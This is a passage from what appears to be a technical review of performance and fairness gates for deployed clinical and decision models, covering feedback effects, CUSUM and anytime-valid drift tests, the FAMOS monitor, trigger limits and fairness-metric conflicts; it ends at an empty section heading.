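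If the hospital randomises treatment, it sets each patient's probability of being treated and doesn't have to estimate it. The simulated randomisation still favoured the recommended treatment, but less strongly than doctors would. However, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, legal and clinical constraints can rule out leaving a group untreated. Withholding treatment would be hard to defend for patients at high risk of septic shock, but much easier to defend when the treatment is a follow-up appointment of uncertain value.

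The monitor can also check for over-confident predictions. The model predicts a risk for each possible treatment, and the monitor compares the outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. Among the corrected methods, this was consistently the best at detecting deterioration across twelve simulated settings, and it worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised ones. It still assumes that the records contain the reasons for treatment. It also reacts to small groups for which the model was poorly calibrated from the start, so a hospital would need to recalibrate the model before relying on this method.

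The uncorrected monitor was the fastest when performance fell for all patients, largely because the apparent accuracy of its alerts had already dropped when doctors began using them. In other settings, it was among the slowest.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the system's recommendations, a less technical step that every hospital could take. If clinicians nearly always follow them and the alerts look increasingly wrong, successful treatment is a likely explanation. They also favour trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use the model and compare patients' outcomes. Such trials answer the most important question, whether using the model improves outcomes, but can take years, which is too slow for a gate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a method designed to distinguish drift caused by the model's own predictions from drift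 with outside causes, which would help staff decide what to do after a gate is triggered.

Until a hospital has made one of these corrections, it seems unwise to close a gate automatically based on the share of correct alerts when those alerts lead to effective treatment. The hospital can still use that metric to trigger an investigation.

### FAMOS in two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that combines several proxies. They simulated live use by running two commercial programs for reading chest X-rays on past images from two NHS trusts, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. The system tracked three signals. It kept the images at each hospital and sent only summary results to a central dashboard, on average 20 seconds after an image arrived.

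The first was image quality. Software converted each X-ray into a set of numbers and flagged those whose numbers were far from the rest. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at site 1, and most had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient. But the limit was set slightly above the 90th percentile of those same images, so a little under 10% would have exceeded it whatever their quality. The method can find the worst images in a batch, but the number flagged doesn't show whether the batch is good.

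The second signal was how often each program reported each finding, adjusted for the patient's age and sex. CUSUM charts were used to check for a doubling or halving of the odds that a finding was reported. Four charts signalled. One program reported diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other reported mediastinal masses more often.

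Those four signals may be due to chance. Each chart had about a 5% probability of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts. Tracking 20 findings in each of two programs, in both directions, would already take 80 charts, which would produce four false alarms on average. Without confirmed diagnoses, the study can't show whether any of the signals reflected a real change in accuracy.

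The third signal was how often readers agreed with the program. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected its output on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at around 72% at site 1, but at site 2 the fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Over-reliance is a plausible explanation, because the readers at site 2 were trainee radiologists fitting the work around clinical duties, while those at site 1 were experienced reporting radiographers with dedicated time. But the trainees may instead have learned when the program was right. No individual reader crossed the control limits, and one at site 2 became less inclined to agree.

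Image-quality and output results exist only for site 1. The platform kept the underlying data for 30 days, and the team extracted the data from site 2 after that period had passed. A live gate could easily lose data the same way. If a hospital deletes predictions after 30 days and the labels take 180 days to arrive, it can never match the two. The retention period has to cover the longest label delay plus the time needed to investigate a trigger.

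FAMOS is a monitor rather than a gate, and Luis and colleagues leave the limits for escalation to future work.

### Buying labels with random review

When labels don't arrive on their own, a hospital can pay experts to label a sample of cases. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose this for programs that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which British rules don't yet allow. Radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays the program called normal, because the hospital would otherwise lose the usual comparison between their reports and the program's.

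Random selection matters because cases that reach staff through complaints or incident reports are unlikely to be typical. But serious errors are rare, so a random sample will contain few of them. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 chest X-rays a week, 300 of them abnormal, a program that catches 99% of abnormal images and clears half of the normal ones would call 353 images normal, three of them wrongly. If radiologists re-read a random tenth of the 353, they would find a missed abnormality about once every three weeks. At that rate, they would need months to notice that misses had doubled.

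Reviewers can find more errors by also examining cases that are especially likely to be wrong or dangerous, as long as they keep the two samples separate when estimating the overall error rate. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends both kinds of sample for an AI judge, and says reviewers should check outputs the judge rejected as well as those it accepted. It also recommends re-running a fixed set of labelled cases, which is an easy way to detect that a vendor has changed the software. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which an older language model, GPT-4, gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later. But a fixed set can't show how the system handles current patients.

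Software can produce some labels with less human effort. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the imaging AI's predictions. Staff then inspect the disagreements. The language model can extract diagnoses incorrectly, and if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report, the label isn't fully independent of that answer. For the same reason, human reviewers should make their own reading before they see the system's.

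Expert review works best when the evidence already exists, as it does in an X-ray. It doesn't remove the feedback problem, because no expert can be sure from a treated patient's chart what would have happened without treatment.

A hospital can combine proxies with human review. A jump in alert volume could trigger human review of every case that night, and the reviewers would produce labels far faster than routine sampling. The hospital could then use those labels to decide whether to suspend the system or restore full use.

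## Setting the trigger limit

A model whose true error rate stays at 5% will have weeks with 3% errors and weeks with 9%, purely by chance. If the trigger limit is close to normal performance, the gate will therefore close in some weeks when the model has not gotten worse. Setting the limit further from normal makes these false alarms rare, but a real failure then has to produce more errors before the gate closes. Better statistical methods ease this trade-off but don't remove it.

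### Why a weekly test raises so many false alarms

Suppose a hospital gets labels for 20 cases a day, or 140 a week, and the model normally gets 5% wrong, which is seven errors a week. A conventional test at the 5% level would raise an alarm in any week with 12 or more errors, since luck alone produces such a week about 5% of the time. The chance of no false alarms in 52 independent weeks is $0.95^{52}$, or 7%. The hospital therefore has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year and should expect two or three.

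Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that target when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data came in, the share of runs where it had been wrong at least once soon rose well past 10%.

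Dividing the 5% by the number of looks reduces false alarms but slows detection. With 52 looks, the alarm would need 17 errors in a week, and the chance of a false alarm in a year would fall to about 3%. But if the error rate doubled to 10%, each week would have only a 23% chance of reaching 17 errors, so detection would take about four weeks, or 600 cases, on average. Detection is slow because the count resets each week. Three consecutive weeks with 14 errors each are strong evidence of a problem but would not trigger the alarm.

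### CUSUM, step by step

A CUSUM carries the evidence over from one case to the next. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, it compares how likely each outcome is at the two rates. An error is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, while a correct result is slightly less likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into points that can be added up:

$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} = +0.693 \text{ for an error}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = -0.054 \text{ for a correct case}$$

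The total starts at zero and never goes below it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of points for case $t$, and the gate acts when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$, for example 4. Six errors in a row would be enough, and so would ten errors in 60 cases. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would push $S_t$ far below zero, and a later failure would have to bring it back up before it could count toward the limit.

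At an error rate of 5%, the points average −0.0167 per case, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 10% they average +0.0207, so it climbs. The standard approximation gives:

$$\text{cases to detect the rise} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{0.0207}, \qquad \text{cases between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{0.0167}$$

With a limit of 4, detection takes about 150 cases (the figure behind the earlier estimates of what delay costs), and a false alarm comes about every 3,000 cases. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the approximation ignores the fact that the total usually jumps a little past the limit. Other limits give the following:

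| Limit | Cases to detect a rise to 10% | Cases between false alarms | False alarms a year at 20 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 260 | 28 |
| 3 | 100 | 960 | 8 |
| 4 | 150 | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 195 | 8,500 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 240 | 24,000 | 0.3 |

Starting from a limit of 3, each extra point delays the trigger by just under 50 cases and makes false alarms roughly three times rarer, which is usually worth the delay.

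At 20 cases a day, a CUSUM with a limit of 4 raises a false alarm about every five months, which is no better than the naive weekly test. But it detects the same rise faster than the weekly test, which needs about 185 cases. The difference in speed grows as the hospital demands fewer false alarms. A CUSUM tuned to match the corrected weekly test, with one false alarm in about 29 years, would detect the rise in about 350 cases, while the corrected weekly test would need 600.

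The right limit also depends on volume. With a limit of 4, a system that makes 2,000 decisions a day would raise a false alarm every day and a half. A limit of about 9.4 would reduce that to one a year, and detection would still take only about 410 cases, or five hours of traffic (plus any label delay). So it makes sense to choose the acceptable time between false alarms first and calculate the limit from it.

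Three things can upset these figures:

- The real change may differ from the one the CUSUM was designed for. With a limit of 4, a jump to 20% errors takes about 40 cases to detect, and a rise to 7% takes about 500.
- The normal error rate is itself an estimate. If the hospital measured 5% on 500 cases, the true rate could easily be 6%, and false alarms would then come about every 1,000 cases instead of every 3,000.
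- Errors may get their labels sooner than correct results do. A death within 180 days is known the day it happens, while survival takes the full 180 days to confirm. Adding cases in the order their labels arrive would then produce a burst of apparent errors, so the hospital should wait until a whole day's cases have had time to mature.

### CUSUM on a daily metric

The same method works for a metric that the hospital calculates daily, such as the AUC. The chart subtracts a fixed allowance from each day's shortfall below the normal level, then adds up the results. The allowance is usually half the drop that the hospital wants to detect.

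At the US Food and Drug Administration, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), simulated a metric that drops from 0.86 to 0.83 and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Allowance | Limit | Days to detect the drop | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 27 | 404 |
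| 0.03 | 0.25 | 37 | 1,251 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 424 | 62,519 |

The last row means one false alarm in 171 years but 14 months of undetected failure. A badly tuned CUSUM can be several times slower than necessary. The drop was 0.03, so the usual allowance would have been half that, 0.015. With an allowance of 0.05, the total still tended to fall after the drop, so only a chance run of poor results could trigger the alarm. By the standard approximation, an allowance of 0.015 and a higher limit would have given the same 8,197 days between false alarms and detected the drop in about 40 days instead of 184.

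The time between false alarms is also harder to predict than the delay. When Prathapan and colleagues replaced the simulated metric with the AUC of a small classifier, the delays hardly changed, but the time between false alarms fell from 1,251 days to 474 in one case and from 62,519 days to 9,935 in the other. A hospital should probably treat a calculated interval between false alarms as optimistic and check it against its own past data.

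*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on mammograms. The test tracked the share of scans that the AI called negative, which needs no labels. On average, it detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations in five days, with 293 days between false alarms. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates the CUSUM settings for an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates how long detecting a given drop would take.

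### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever raising one, no matter how long the gate runs or how often it checks.

These tests work like a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. Each error doubles the money, and each correct case multiplies it by 0.947. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because $0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.947 \approx 1$. A process like this, which is not expected to grow while the claim is true, is called a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A gate that closes at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever closing when the error rate is within the 5% limit.

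The CUSUM above makes the same bet, since 0.693 and −0.054 are the logarithms of 2 and 0.947. But its floor at zero tops the gambler back up to one unit whenever a loss leaves less than that. Without the top-up, the gambler slowly loses money while the model works well, so a later rise in errors takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises to 10% on the first day, the gambler reaches 20 units after about 145 cases. If it rises after 1,000 normal cases, reaching 20 units takes about 950 more. Much of the research on these tests tries to reduce that added delay.

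Podkopaev and Ramdas built their test from confidence bounds. They calculate an upper bound $U$ on the model's original error rate from a labelled sample, and a lower bound $L_t$ on its error rate in live use that stays valid at every moment. The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the user sets beforehand. Because $U$ allows for uncertainty about the starting level, the test avoids the problem of a poorly measured baseline. It needs labels (though they may arrive late), a measure of error with a fixed maximum, and cases that are independent of each other. It doesn't require the live data to be stable.

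In their experiments, many visible changes to images did little harm to model performance, and the test rarely raised an alarm for them. A digit-recognition model performed well under several kinds of distortion but failed consistently when the digits were shifted sideways, a change a person would barely notice. At a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest fog added to photographs consistently triggered the alarm. Amoukou and colleagues' label-free method adapts this test by replacing true errors with estimated ones.

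The test's main weakness for a gate is that, when conditions keep changing, it tracks the average error rate since the start. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of its first 9,000 cases and on 20% after that, and the gate is set to close when the average passes 10%. The average won't reach 10% for another 4,500 cases, and allowing for uncertainty adds to the delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, which fixes this problem but changes the guarantee back to one about the average time between false alarms.

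In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the current error rate instead of the average. Their gambler adjusts the size of each bet according to recent errors, and the cases don't have to be independent. The method still needs a bounded measure of error and a label after each decision. They tried it on data including satellite images of land use changing over the years and measurements from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. Comparing the running average with the limit reacted early but raised many false alarms. The betting tests kept false alarms within the guaranteed 10% but took longer to detect real violations.

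Timans and colleagues also run one test for each possible decision cut-off and drop any whose error rate becomes too high. When none is left, the model needs a more substantial update. But the guarantee covers each cut-off separately, so it doesn't protect a hospital that keeps moving to whichever cut-off currently looks best.

### Ignoring harmless changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks as evidence instead. The software gives each new case a score for how unusual it is, such as the gap between the prediction and the outcome, and ranks that score among those of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that some ranks will come up more often than others.

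The basic version of this test, a conformal martingale, reacts to any change, including a harmless one such as an influx of younger patients who are easier to predict. WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble current patients, so that a shift in the mix of patients doesn't count as evidence by itself. A second test looks only at the inputs. If both tests raise an alarm, the patients have probably become too different for reweighting to work. If only the main test does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The tests described above can't distinguish these two cases, and knowing which one applies helps in deciding what to do next.

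The guarantee depends on the weights being right, and the software has to estimate them. It also requires that each new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Early versions of the paper left out this second condition, and Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theorem. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments. Another drawback is that the gambler can bet on unusually small errors as well as large ones, so an unexplained improvement could also trigger the alarm.

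On medical-spending data with a harmless shift, the basic test raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. On three datasets with harmful shifts, WATCH was also much faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test when both had to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. When both instead had to average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, the gap mostly disappeared:

| Dataset | Chance of any false alarm: WATCH / Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average time between false alarms: WATCH / Podkopaev and Ramdas |
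|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 / 537 cases | 102 / 111 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 / 603 cases | 156 / 154 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 / 803 cases | 143 / 193 cases |

The choice of guarantee can thus matter more than the choice of method.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses the problem of the gambler who goes broke during a long normal period. Its method divides the starting money among many gamblers, one for each future case, and each keeps their share in cash until that case arrives. The gambler who starts just after the failure still has their whole stake, though it is small. The user chooses only the acceptable chance of a false alarm and how much confidence to require in the reference data.

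In simulations, an earlier test by Shaer and colleagues took 24 cases to detect a shift that began immediately and 216 to detect the same shift after 4,000 normal cases. The new test's delay grew by only two to four cases each time the normal period became about 2.7 times longer. After 8,000 clean photographs, it needed 51 cases to detect corrupted ones, while the earlier test needed 245. Liu and colleagues also prove that the delay must grow somewhat with the normal period for any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

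This test compares a score, such as the model's confidence, with a fixed reference sample, so it needs no labels. It can therefore detect a change in the scores but not whether the change is harmful. It also assumes that scores in normal operation come from the same distribution as the sample. A hospital whose patients change with the seasons would violate that assumption.

For most hospital gates, guaranteeing an average time between false alarms seems more useful than guaranteeing that a false alarm will probably never happen. Staff will investigate a false alarm and reopen the gate, so the stricter guarantee adds little benefit and makes real alarms much slower. Prinster and colleagues themselves describe the stricter guarantee as sometimes too strong. It makes sense where a single wrong closure would do lasting damage.

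### Where the tolerable level comes from

None of these methods determines how many errors are too many. The easiest way to set that limit is to use the system's own past performance. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set a limit this way at a hospital in Sichuan. The tool in that study uses a measurement that takes minutes to predict whether the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resists carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics. The usual laboratory test, which takes two to three days, supplies the label.

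A companion program raises an alert if any of four metrics falls below a preset target:

| Metric | Target | Measured in the 2026 monitoring run |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of resistant samples caught) | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Specificity (share of susceptible samples cleared) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | not reported |
| Matthews correlation between predictions and outcomes | 0.50 | not reported |

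Li and colleagues describe the targets as a reasoned but unvalidated procedure and expect to revise them. At least two need attention, including the accuracy target. In the 2026 data, 88% of samples were susceptible, so a tool that called every sample susceptible would meet the accuracy target while detecting no resistant bacteria. Such a tool would fail the recall target, but the accuracy target adds very little.

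The recall target has a different problem because the protocol doesn't set how many cases to calculate recall on, which leaves the false-alarm rate undefined. The hospital saw about 11 resistant samples a month. If it recalculated recall every month, an unchanged tool would fall below 0.55 by chance in more than a third of months. If it used all 75 resistant samples from 2026, the probability would be about 7%.

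Targets based on past performance can also be too high. When Li and colleagues chose the decision cut-off using the 2026 data itself, the tool caught 69% of resistant samples. When they fixed the cut-off beforehand using the 2024–2025 data, it caught 49%, already below the recall target. If a hospital bases its trigger limit on results from a cut-off chosen in hindsight, the gate may close soon after launch even though nothing has got worse.

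The main problem with basing the limit on past performance is that this performance may never have been good enough, as with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A clinical tolerance avoids this because it is based on how much error patients can bear. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) suggest that each laboratory define acceptable burdens of false positives and false negatives, and what counts as a meaningful improvement over its existing way of working. They reject a universal number, which seems right, because the same miss rate has different consequences for a tool that replaces a check than for one that adds a check. If a law or contract sets a maximum, the hospital's own tolerance can only be stricter. Limits on differences between groups raise further problems, especially when the groups are small.

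### Weighing a wrong closure against a missed failure

The hospital can also derive the tolerable level from the fallback. It should keep using the system as long as that costs less than closing the gate. If the fallback gets a share $f$ of cases wrong and costs $w$ more per case to run, and an error costs $c$ on average, the break-even error rate is

$$p^* = f + \frac{w}{c}$$

Suppose the fallback is a nurse who gets 8% of cases wrong and costs an extra $20 per case. If an error costs $1,000, the system is worth using until its error rate reaches 10%. At $10,000 per error, the break-even rate falls to 8.2%. When errors are very costly, the limit is close to the fallback's own error rate, so a hospital that has never measured that rate can't set the limit properly.

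The same reasoning helps to choose the CUSUM limit. This example uses the hospital with 20 cases a day and assumes one real failure a year that doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%. If a wrong closure does as much harm as one extra error, the best whole-number limit in the table above is 4. Lowering it would add more harm from wrong closures than it would prevent in errors, and raising it would add more harm from errors than it would prevent in wrong closures. The best limit rises to 6 if a wrong closure does as much harm as ten extra errors, or if it does as much harm as one but real failures come only once in ten years. Label delay adds the same number of errors at every limit, so it doesn't affect the choice.

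These costs are guesses, but they don't affect the result much. A tenfold change in the cost of a wrong closure moves the limit by only two points and the delay by about 100 cases.

Staff capacity can be the tighter constraint. *From model failure to system harm* notes that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and a team investigating false alarms from gates probably responds the same way. If the team can properly investigate one alarm a month and looks after 30 models, each model can have at most one false alarm every 30 months. At 20 cases a day, that requires a limit of about 5.7, which delays detection by about 230 cases. A hospital that wants faster detection has to hire more investigators or gate fewer models.

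### When a change is significant

A change that passes the limit can still need judgement. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of a working group hosted by the British medicines regulator, the MHRA. The group recommends judging drift by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact.

A trigger limit mainly sets how far performance can fall, but how fast it falls affects who should respond. A committee can discuss a decline of a point a year, but if performance collapses overnight, the gate has to act first. In one case described in the review, a breast-screening AI began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI itself hadn't changed. With monthly checks, that could have continued for weeks.

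The cause of a change matters because some changes come from the labels. Rotalinti and colleagues mention hospitals that define sepsis differently and a switch from one system of diagnostic codes to another. Either could push a metric past its limit even if the model's predictions for patients stay the same. The gate may still have to close, because nobody can tell at first whether the patients or the codes have changed. If the codes have changed, the labels need to be fixed. Impact matters too, so the limit should be higher for a rise in errors that delays a routine scan than for an equal rise that leaves septic patients untreated.

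### Warning and stop levels

A ladder with an intermediate state needs two limits. Yousef and colleagues recommend defining warning and stop thresholds, with responses ranging from investigation to temporary suspension when safety is threatened.

With the CUSUM above, the hospital could set the warning at 3 and the stop at 6. At 20 cases a day, it would get about eight false warnings a year but only one false stop about every three years. If there were a real rise to 10%, the warning would come after about 100 cases and the stop about 140 cases later. Staff would have roughly a week in between to check the data feed, review extra cases and decide whether to act sooner. The total has to keep running after a warning, because resetting it to zero each time would make the stop come much later.

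The warning should lead to a definite action, such as human review of every case, or people will soon ignore it. Li and colleagues' protocol requires immediate retraining after any alert. Yousef and colleagues oppose such rules and want retraining only after staff have found the cause. Their approach seems safer, since an alert may be a false alarm or the result of bad labels, and retraining on bad labels would build the error into the model. As a safeguard, Li and colleagues require the new model to at least match the current one on recent data. But after a genuine alert the current model has got worse, so matching it is a weak test.

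### Fixing the limits in advance

If staff choose a limit after the metric has started to fall, they will be tempted to set it just below the latest figure. They may be under pressure to keep a popular system running, and each small adjustment can look reasonable. The statistical guarantees also stop applying, because they hold only if the rule doesn't depend on the results.

Several recent proposals therefore call for setting the rule before launch. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* recommends establishing monitoring thresholds, recalibration triggers and rollback procedures before an AI system enters a trial. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* advises organisations to define in advance which signals lead to which response.

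The written rule for the CUSUM in this example would include the metric, the unit of counting, the decision cut-off in use, and the normal error rate with the number of cases used to estimate it. It would also include the warning and stop limits, the action to take at each limit, the expected time between false alarms, and the expected delay. The hospital can then replay the rule on a year or two of its own records before launch to check whether false alarms are as rare as the formula predicts.

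Limits need to change when the hospital moves the decision cut-off, replaces a scanner or learns that its estimate of normal performance was wrong. The hospital can allow these changes at scheduled reviews, with the reasons recorded, and forbid them while an alarm is open.

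## Gates on fairness metrics

Checking a limit on the difference between groups means splitting the same patients or applicants by age, sex or race, so each group's figure comes from fewer cases than the overall error rate. The smallest group may supply only a few dozen cases a month. Fairness metrics can also conflict with one another, and all of them require knowing each person's group, which many organisations don't record.

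### The four-fifths rule as a trigger limit

The most familiar fairness limit comes from hiring. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. As a gate, this rule would set a minimum of 0.8 for the impact ratio that New York City requires employers to publish.

Suppose a system selects 20% of people in both groups in the long run, and the smaller group has 100 people. For simplicity, assume the larger group's observed rate is exactly 20%. The gate then closes if the smaller group's rate is below 16%, which means the system selected 15 people or fewer. Chance alone produces such a result about 13% of the time. If the gate checks 100 new people every month, it has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

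In practice, the larger group's rate varies too. If both groups have 100 people and either could come out lower, each check has roughly a 42% chance of a false alarm. False alarms are a bigger problem when selections are rare. With a true rate of 2% and a comparison rate of exactly 2%, the smaller group averages two selections, and the gate closes by chance 40% of the time. The 1978 guidelines warn about small numbers, but a gate that copies only the 0.8 threshold leaves out that warning.

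One remedy is a confidence bound. The gate closes only if the result would be surprising (less than 5% likely) for a group whose true rate was 16%. With 100 people, that means nine selections or fewer. Another remedy is a longer window with more people in it:

| People in the smaller group | Rule | Closes when both true rates are 20% | Closes when the smaller group's true rate is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
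| 100 | Observed ratio below 0.8 | 13% | 86% |
| 100 | 95% confidence bound below 0.8 | 0.2% | 23% |
| 500 | Observed ratio below 0.8 | 1% | over 99% |
| 500 | 95% confidence bound below 0.8 | under 0.01% | 82% |

With 100 people, the confidence bound nearly eliminates false alarms but misses a serious disparity three times out of four. A 500-person window does better on both counts but responds slowly. If ten people from the smaller group arrive each week, filling it takes almost a year. If the group's true rate fell from 20% to 12%, the average over the latest 500 people would take about 25 weeks to drop below 16%, compared with five weeks for the latest 100.

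A CUSUM on the smaller group's selections is a better compromise. When designed for the same fall, with a limit of 4, it detects the fall after about 134 people and raises a false alarm about once every 1,900 people. At ten people a week, detection takes about 13 weeks and false alarms are nearly four years apart. The method assumes that the larger group's rate holds steady, so a general fall in selections would also trigger an alarm.

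The gate needs an "insufficient data" state for groups with fewer cases than a minimum the organisation sets beforehand. This state should lead to action, such as human review of the group's cases until enough have accumulated. If the software treats "insufficient data" as a pass, the gate will not protect the smallest groups.

The direction of the limit should depend on whether selection is a benefit, as the four-fifths rule assumes. When selection means an investigation, as in Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the disadvantaged group is the one the system selects more often.

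### Metrics that can't all be equal

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The vendor replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups.

Both sides could be right. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved closely related results about this conflict. If two groups have different base rates (the share of people who truly have the outcome), an imperfect system can't give them equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal predictive value. Predictive value is the share of flags that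 are right. Chouldechova's version follows from one identity:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the base rate and $PPV$ the predictive value. If $PPV$ and $FNR$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, $FPR$ has to differ. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 100 |
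| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 90 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 40% |

To raise group B's predictive value to 60% without missing more people, the system would have to cut its wrong flags from 90 to 40. Group B's false positive rate would then be 4.4%, less than half of group A's.

A gate with several fairness limits can therefore be impossible to satisfy. Suppose it allows a gap of two percentage points in each error rate and ten in predictive value. If group A's figures stay the same, group B's predictive value can reach only about 46% within the error-rate limits, which is 14 points below group A's. The gate would never open, because fixing one breach would cause another.

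A fall in the base rate alone can also breach a limit on predictive value, as with the veterans' risk score. If the condition became half as common in group B and the error rates stayed the same, group B's predictive value would fall from 40% to 24%.

It seems best to set a hard limit only on the fairness metric closest to the harm. That is probably the false negative rate for a sepsis alert and the false positive rate for fraud investigations. Alsayed's Fairness Disagreement Index is meant to measure how strongly such metrics conflict, but it can't be used to decide which should take priority.

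### Monitors with a guaranteed margin of error

Once an organisation has chosen a metric, it needs a running estimate with a reliable margin of error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that monitors a stream of events, such as loan applications and the bank's answers, and after each event updates an interval for a fairness measure, such as the difference or ratio between two groups' acceptance rates. The software needs no access to the model, and each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's tests.

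The guarantee is finite-sample, so it holds for any number of observations, however small. It can be pointwise or uniform. A pointwise monitor has, for example, a 95% chance of being right at any one moment chosen in advance, while a uniform monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong. A gate that checks repeatedly needs the uniform version, since a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost surely be wrong at some point, as Cano and colleagues note in their overview of runtime fairness.

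That protection makes the intervals about twice as wide. For a single acceptance rate that never changes, the formulas in the overview give these margins at 95% confidence:

| People observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | ±28 points |
| 1,000 | ±4 points | ±9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3 points |

Measuring a gap in selection rates between two groups requires an interval for each group's rate. With 100 people in each group, adding the two uniform margins gives about ±59 percentage points, which is useless for a gate. With 10,000 in each, the total is about ±6 points. The formulas allow for the worst case, a rate near 50%, so a method designed for lower selection rates could give narrower margins.

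The monitors also assume that the probabilities of events never change. Henzinger and colleagues model the decision-maker and its applicants as a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current state. If the monitor can't observe every state, for instance because credit scores are hidden, the process must also have settled into a steady pattern. The monitor then needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. With a mixing time of $\tau$ steps, the pointwise margin for a single rate becomes $3\sqrt{\tau}$ times as wide. Even at $\tau = 1$, the monitor needs nine times as many observations for the same precision.

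The monitor assumes fixed probabilities, which is awkward for a gate meant to detect change. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, it averages over the whole period, so it reacts slowly to a gap that opens late. Restarting it every quarter would help, but the intervals would be wide again after each restart.

An earlier method handles changes that the decisions themselves cause in the population. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) simulates a bank whose customers gain a point of credit score when they repay a loan and lose one when they default. To track the current gap in average scores between two groups, the monitor subtracts the known changes from the scores it observes, estimates each group's starting average, and adds the changes back.

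The simulation compared a bank that only maximised its reward with one that also gave creditworthy applicants in both groups an equal chance of a loan. The gap in credit scores between the groups ended up smaller under the bank that only maximised reward. Lending more freely to a group with a high default rate can lower its scores, so a lending system could pass a gate on approval rates while that group's credit got worse.

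The monitor's corrections require knowing exactly how each repayment or default changes the group's average. A real bank rarely knows this, since customers also borrow elsewhere. A small constant error in the assumed change would accumulate with every loan, while the reported interval kept shrinking. The model also treats repayment as immediate, although in practice the label can arrive years later.

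### Shields that overrule individual decisions

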